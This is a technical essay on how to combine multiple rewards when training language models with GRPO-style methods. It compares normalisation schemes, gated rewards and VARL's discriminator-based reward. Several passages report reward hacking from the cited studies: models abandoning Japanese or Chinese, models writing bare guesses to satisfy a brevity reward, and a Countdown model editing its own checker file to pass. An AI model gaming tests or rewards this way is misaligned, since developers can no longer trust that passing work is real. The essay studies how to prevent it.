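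GRPO can still rank replies within a group. If one group contained totals of 0, 1 and 2, the reply with 2 points would get the highest advantage. But GRPO loses the comparison between groups, so the better reply to a prompt gets no larger an advantage when it is better in two ways than when it is better in one.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, call this a collapse of the reward signal. Their remedy, developed at NVIDIA, is to standardise each reward separately and then add the results:

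A = w₁ × (r₁ − mean of r₁) / (standard deviation of r₁) + the same for r₂, and so on

When two replies have total rewards of 0 and 1, the criterion that only one reply meets gives them advantages of −1 and +1, and the criterion that neither meets adds nothing. When the totals are 0 and 2, both criteria contribute, so the advantages are −2 and +2. GDPO then rescales the advantages across the whole batch of prompts, which keeps updates from growing as developers add more rewards.

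This repair does not help when the two criteria disagree. If one reply is right but curt and the other is warm but wrong, both get a total reward of 1, and both GRPO and GDPO give them advantages of zero. With equal weights, the same happens in a group of three where two replies meet only the first criterion and one meets only the second, although Liu and colleagues suggest that GDPO would still give them different advantages. The standardised scores are 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41 for the first criterion and the opposite for the second, so they cancel.

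### Experiments with separate normalisation

Liu and colleagues first compared the two methods on tool calling, in which a model chooses a software function and fills in its inputs. The model received one reward for a correct call and another for the required format. Averaged over five runs, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct reached 30.2% accuracy and 76.3% correct format with GRPO, and 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct format with GDPO. They also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, which makes (0, 1) and (0, 2) produce different advantages. This version reached 29.3% accuracy, but the model never learned the format.

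The second task combined correctness in mathematics with a limit of 4,000 tokens per response. Before training with either method, a 1.5B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 29.8% on AIME, and 91.5% of its responses were over the limit. GRPO reduced that share to 10.8% but lowered the AIME score to 23.1%. With GDPO, only 6.5% of responses were over the limit, and the score was almost unchanged at 29.4%.

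In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) had already proposed standardising each reward separately, though without the rescaling across the batch. They were concerned that the reward with the largest spread dominates a plain sum. If two unrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the advantage computed from their plain sum has a correlation of 0.20 with the first and 0.98 with the second. Standardising them separately makes both correlations 0.71.

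The MO-GRPO paper tested combined rewards on translation from English into easily readable Japanese, adding an automatic score for accuracy to another for readability. The readability score varied more. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, trained with GRPO on the sum, learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. In one example it returned a simplified English sentence, which the readability program scored at 0.99. GPT-4o-mini preferred this model's translations to the untrained model's only 35.6% of the time, compared with 68.8% for the model trained with MO-GRPO.

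A better readability score would have prevented much of the damage. In a similar test with Chinese, 68.7% of the GRPO model's outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 5.6% for MO-GRPO. When Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty for writing in the wrong language, these figures fell to 1.2% for GRPO and 0.6% for MO-GRPO, and the two methods had similar win rates against the untrained model, at 71.5% and 74.0%. The study did not have people rate the translations.

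Ichihara and colleagues also tried two conflicting rewards, a reward model that tends to give long replies higher scores and a score for staying close to the length of a reference reply. GRPO raised Qwen's reward model score from 5.55 to 5.81 but lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO left both scores almost unchanged, at 5.51 and 0.44. The researchers consider this the right outcome when both rewards matter, though it also means that the training achieved very little.

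An independent comparison found less benefit from normalising rewards separately. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, trained coding models on a sum of seven rewards, including ones for running without errors, passing every test and running quickly. On average across four coding benchmarks, GDPO and GRPO scored within 0.2 points of each other for models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. At 7 billion, GDPO scored 48.9% and GRPO 47.3%.

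Their own method, CorrGRPO, did better than both at every model size and reached 51.5% with the largest model. It keeps the plain sum, subtracts the mean, and divides by a number that depends on how the rewards correlate instead of how much they vary. In the example with two replies, this gives advantages of −0.5 and +0.5 whether the better reply meets one criterion or two. CorrGRPO therefore has the flaw that GDPO was designed to fix, yet it outperformed GDPO, so the collapse, though real, may not be the main reason that sums of rewards train badly.

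### Why a small weight may not stay small

With GRPO, giving tone a smaller weight than correctness does not always reduce its influence. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and a warm tone earns 0.1, and the question is so hard that all four sampled replies are wrong. Two of them are warm. The rewards are 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0, with a mean and standard deviation of 0.05, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The advantages would be the same if warmth earned 10 points. For the same reason, R1's language reward had its greatest influence on problems the model always solved.

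Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, show how much damage this can do. They trained Qwen3 models on hard mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for using fewer than 200 tokens. Short correct solutions exist, so the two rewards are compatible. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B. "Solved" is the percentage of problems the model got right at least once in four attempts.

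| Reward | Solved | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.6 | 497 |
| Correctness only | 63.4 | 310 |
| Correctness + brevity, equal weights | 22.0 | 9 |
| 0.9 × correctness + 0.1 × brevity | 21.3 | 9 |
| MO-GRPO | 21.7 | 9 |
| One point only for answers both right and brief | 21.9 | 9 |
| Brevity counts only if the answer is right | 58.1 | 175 |

With the sums, the model stopped working through the problems and wrote only a guess. Neither separate normalisation nor cutting the weight on brevity to 0.1 prevented this. In another experiment, Li, Woo and colleagues planted a faulty reward for negative answers. The 0.9 and 0.1 weights protected the 4B model, which still solved 61.6% of problems, but not the 1.7B model, which fell to 4.0%.

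They also prove, for a simplified model with two kinds of behaviour, that GRPO on any symmetric combination of the rewards ends up favouring the one that is easier to earn, even if the model starts out favouring the harder one. The model earns the easier reward more often, so training reinforces the behaviour behind it more quickly, and the model then samples that behaviour more.

Tone is different from brevity and negative answers, but the result might carry over, since writing "I know this is scary" is much easier than solving a competition problem. Summed rewards don't always collapse, though. In the small LessWrong experiment that combined accuracy and format, both improved.

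Normalising each reward separately also changes the weights, because dividing by the standard deviation makes a reward count more when success or failure is rare. Suppose four of eight replies are right, and the only warm reply is wrong. A right answer contributes +1 and a wrong one −1. Warmth contributes +2.65 to the warm reply and −0.38 to the others. The warm, wrong reply scores +1.65 and each curt, right reply +0.62, although the developer gave both rewards the same weight. These replies would have tied in a plain sum of the two rewards.

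That worry is greatest when one of the rewards concerns safety. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a paper on training AI agents to act as caregivers, criticises GDPO for treating safety as just one of five normalised rewards. With equal weights, high scores on the other four could offset a low safety score.

### Rewarding tone only when the answer is right

The last row of the table uses a gate: the reward for brevity pays out only if the answer is correct. Applied to tone, the formula that Li, Woo and colleagues use becomes

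reward = correct × (1 + λ × tone) / (1 + λ)

where "correct" is 1 or 0, tone is a score from 0 to 1, and λ sets the size of the bonus. A wrong answer earns nothing however warm it is. With λ at 1, as in their experiments, a right answer earns 0.5 without the bonus and 1 with it.

A correct answer should earn some reward by itself. The rule that gave a point only for answers both correct and brief did as badly as the summed rewards, probably because a long, correct solution earned nothing while a bare guess sometimes earned the point. The next table compares four rules on a group of four replies to the patient. The numbers are GRPO advantages, except in the second row, which uses separate normalisation without rescaling across the batch.

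| Rule | Curt, right | Warm, right | Warm, wrong | Curt, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 | +1.41 | 0 | −1.41 |
| Each reward normalised separately | 0 | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| Point only if right and warm | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Right answer, plus gated bonus | +0.30 | +1.51 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

Only the gated bonus rewards the curt reply for getting the dose right while discouraging the warm reply that gets it wrong.

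Liu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about weights when they trained a 7B reasoning model with the 4,000-token limit. Cutting the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how many responses broke the limit. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. They then tried paying the length reward only for correct answers, with these results on AIME:

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Responses over the limit (%) |
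|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.4 | 85.6 |
| GRPO, length reward for any answer | 50.2 | 2.1 |
| GDPO, length reward for any answer | 53.1 | 0.2 |
| GRPO, length reward gated | 53.3 | 29.2 |
| GDPO, length reward gated | 57.7 | 12.3 |

The gate raised accuracy with both methods but also produced more long responses. Only the combination of a gate and separate normalisation beat the starting model. Once the gate was in place, lowering the weight on length steadily produced more long responses, as expected.

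Other developers use variations on the same idea. *What Broke & Why* recommends gating for agents that search for information. Its formula starts with F1, a score from 0 to 1 for how well the answer matches the reference, and adds F1 × sigmoid(F1) × (the other rewards). The multiplier on the other rewards is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 for one that scores 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect one. *StructReward* (2026), which deals with reasoning about images, gates only some of the rewards. A correct format earns 0.10 even if the answer is wrong, and a right answer earns 0.25. Following the reference steps earns roughly another 0.75, but only if the answer is right.

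A gate that opens only at a perfect score can't work for qualities such as helpfulness, where a reward model gives a continuous score and there is no line between right and wrong. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, multiply the two scores instead. If R is the main reward and S the extra one, the reward R × S differs from its group average by

R × (S − average S) + (average S) × (R − average R) − covariance of R and S

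In the first term, an improvement in S counts in proportion to R, which is why this behaves like a gate. The improvement is worth five times as much in a response that scores 1 on the main reward as in one that scores 0.2, whereas in a sum it would count equally in both. Li, Lou and colleagues used this to discourage long responses, setting S to 1 / (1 + α × length / average length), where α sets the strength of the penalty. In one comparison on AIME, ordinary GRPO solved 41.0% of problems with about 12,900 tokens per response, and their method solved 44.0% with about 8,800.

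### Learning what human work looks like

All of these formulas need a score for the extra quality. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, learn one from examples of human work, so that developers don't have to define the quality or collect comparisons. Damani also led the MIT work that rewarded models for stating their confidence accurately. The new method is called VARL, for Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning, and its reward is

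reward = correct × D(φ(y))

Here y is the model's response, and D is a discriminator, a second language model that estimates the probability that a person wrote its input. The function φ, called a feature map, determines what that input is.

The policy and the discriminator train together. The policy writes responses, and the discriminator learns to distinguish the correct ones from human examples. As the policy's responses become more human-like, the discriminator has to find subtler differences. Damani and colleagues exclude incorrect responses from the discriminator's training because its scores for them never affect the reward.

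If the discriminator were perfect, its score for a given feature would be

D = share among human examples / (share among human examples + share among the policy's responses)

Suppose 10% of human stories have an ominous tone but 50% of the policy's do. An ominous story would then get a score D of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or about 0.17. A tone that made up 20% of human stories and 5% of the policy's would score 0.8. The reward for a style falls as the policy overuses it, which discourages the policy from settling on one style. An ordinary reward model would keep giving high scores to the style it rates best, however often the policy used it. When the policy uses every style as often as people do, D is 0.5 for all of them and no longer affects which style the policy chooses.

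The feature map matters because a discriminator will use any difference it can detect. In the story experiment, a discriminator that received the full text relied heavily on length. The policy's stories swung between long and short during training, and the policy received lower rewards. Damani and colleagues got better results when they had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite summarise each story's plot, characters, coherence, style and originality in a few sentences, and gave the discriminator only the summary. For the programming tasks, the feature map removed the model's reasoning and kept the code.

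The reward for a correct response is D itself, which is always between 0 and 1, and a wrong response gets 0. The log-odds of D, a common choice in this kind of training, would be negative for any response the discriminator rated as probably machine-written. A correct response in an unusual style would then score below a wrong one.

### Three tests of VARL

The first test was fixing bugs in Python programs. The researchers had 22,000 training examples in which a person had repaired a faulty program, and they measured how many tokens each repair added or removed. They instructed all the models to correct the code rather than rewrite it.

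VARL raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 50% to 65%, and the sizes of the model's edits closely matched those of human programmers. Training with the tests alone reached similar accuracy, but the model learned to rewrite whole functions. Supervised fine-tuning on the human repairs and training with the discriminator alone both produced small edits but did not improve accuracy much.

In one published example, a program sorted its input incorrectly and used the wrong symbol for powers. The VARL model fixed both lines and changed nothing else. The fine-tuned model fixed only the symbol, and the model trained on tests alone replaced the program with another incorrect one.

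This experiment is the clearest evidence that demonstrations can restore a quality that a correctness reward ignores. But the size of an edit is easy to measure, so a developer could have rewarded small edits directly. The experiment also doesn't test whether programmers found the code easier to read.

The second test used about 25,000 stories that people posted on Reddit in response to writing prompts. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned to write stories from the same prompts, and GPT-5.5 compared its stories with the human ones. VARL raised the model's win rate from 2% to 22%. The baseline without a discriminator had a slightly higher win rate, but its stories became much more alike. More than half were ominous in tone, compared with 10% of the human stories, and 30% were overwritten, compared with almost none for the other methods.

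Damani and colleagues call this baseline RLVR, although no program can verify that a story is good. Its reward came from an LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which decided whether the model's story was better than a person's. The spread of ominous stories is therefore evidence about training on an LLM judge's preferences, not about rewarding correct answers. The experiment does show that a discriminator can limit the damage from those preferences. GPT-5.5 picked the winners and labelled the tone of each story, and no human readers took part.

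The third test gave the model a faulty checker. The model had to solve Countdown, a number puzzle, by combining three or four integers to reach a target. It returned its solution in one file and the checker in another. It was supposed to leave the checker unchanged, but it could earn the reward by altering it. The example solutions came from OpenAI's o4-mini rather than from people, and 10% of them involved cheating.

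Trained on the faulty reward alone, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct altered the test instead of doing the arithmetic. With VARL, true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, nearly as high as with a checker that the model couldn't alter. Cheating began to spread around step 30, but it quickly fell and ended at 1%. The researchers suggest that once cheating became common, the discriminator learned to treat it as a sign that the model had written the answer.

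The result is better than the theory predicts. A perfect discriminator would push the policy towards the examples, including the 10% that cheated. If only 1% of the policy's passing solutions cheated, it would give the cheating solutions a score of 0.1/0.11, or 0.91, and make cheating more attractive. The real discriminator was evidently less exact, but developers who use this method with flawed examples can't count on that.

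### Compared with a KL penalty

A simpler way to use human examples is to fine-tune the model on them first, then train on correctness with a KL penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model. Damani and colleagues tried this with penalty coefficients of 0, 0.001 and 0.01. On Countdown, every version cheated more than 96% of the time. On stories, the strongest penalty kept the writing somewhat closer to human stories but limited the gain in win rate. VARL's stories were even closer to human ones.

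They argue that the penalty works on individual tokens, while style and cheating are properties of a whole response. A solution that alters the test can reuse most of the wording of an honest one, so its penalty is small. The penalty for abandoning a tone is also small, as calculated earlier. But their largest coefficient was a quarter of the 0.04 that *DeepSeekMath* used, so the comparison doesn't rule out that a much stronger penalty would have worked while limiting learning somewhat.

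### Adding the discriminator's score instead

To find out whether the multiplication mattered, Damani and colleagues also trained with

reward = correct + D(φ(y))

For bug fixing, adding the two scores worked about as well as multiplying them. A small edit looks more human and keeps most of the working code, so the two rewards seldom conflict. On Countdown, adding the scores did much worse. A solution that altered the test kept its full point for passing even when the discriminator classified it as a cheat with high confidence. Multiplying the scores gave the same solution almost no reward.

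Because the two scores are multiplied, a human-like response gets no reward if it fails the checker's test, and a response that passes gets little if the discriminator scores it low. The second protection was the important one in Countdown, because the checker was the unreliable part.

Damani and colleagues acknowledge that training two models against each other can be unstable. To limit this, they trained the discriminator for 20 steps before the policy began to learn, showed it a mixture of old and new responses, and paused its training whenever its accuracy reached 80%. They also say that the choice of feature map strongly affects what the model learns, and that the method needs a checker and a fair number of examples, which ranged from 15,000 to 25,000 in their experiments. None of the experiments involved conversation, so we don't yet know whether examples of good nursing or teaching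 would give a model the right tone with a patient or a child.

### When tone and correctness conflict

The hardest case is one where warmth makes the model less accurate. Suppose it gets the patient's dose right 90% of the time when it is curt. How much of that accuracy could it lose in exchange for warmth under each rule?

Suppose a plain style is 90% accurate. If warmth adds 0.1 to the reward, a warm style earns a higher average reward when its accuracy is above 80%. If only correct replies can earn the same bonus (a gated bonus with λ = 0.1), the warm style needs accuracy above 90/1.1, or about 82%. The two rewards are almost equally strict on average, but the gated one gives wrong replies nothing, while the sum gives a warm, wrong reply 0.1, which GRPO can turn into a full-sized advantage when every reply in the group is wrong.

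But a gate can still favor a less accurate style. With λ at 1, the warm style would win with any accuracy above 45%. VARL's product has no λ to tune, which Damani and colleagues present as an advantage, but the discriminator then sets the trade-off between accuracy and style. If curt replies score 0.25 for looking human and warm ones 0.5, the warm style again wins above 45%. The developer influences this trade-off only indirectly, by choosing the examples and the feature map, and it shifts as the discriminator learns. For a medicine dose, a developer would want to set the trade-off deliberately, so that style could make up for only a small loss of accuracy.

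A third option is to give each prompt only one of the rewards. Responses to mathematics problems earn points for correctness, and responses in conversations earn points for tone or character. Guo and colleagues did this with the helpfulness and safety prompts in R1's last stage, and Jagadeesh and colleagues devoted 5% of their training to conversations about beneficial traits. The model then never has to trade one reward against another in the same response, and an easy reward for tone can't make up for a wrong answer to a mathematics problem.

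The trade-off then depends partly on the mix of prompts. GRPO gives the advantages in every group roughly the same scale, so doubling the share of conversations roughly doubles their influence on the model. If the two kinds of training favor different styles, the outcome depends on that share, the order of the stages, and how far habits spread from one kind of prompt to the other. Results so far vary. Jagadeesh et al. and Jiang et al. mixed prompts without hurting mathematics, while Huang et al. ran into their "seesaw" effect and trained in stages instead.

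Rewarding correctness on some prompts and tone on others does not settle how to score a request that needs both, such as a frightened patient's question about a dose. If the developer groups her question with the mathematics prompts, nothing rewards reassuring her. A judge that scores only tone may miss a wrong dose if the question is grouped with the conversations instead. The same reply needs both scores, and the developer needs a rule for combining them.
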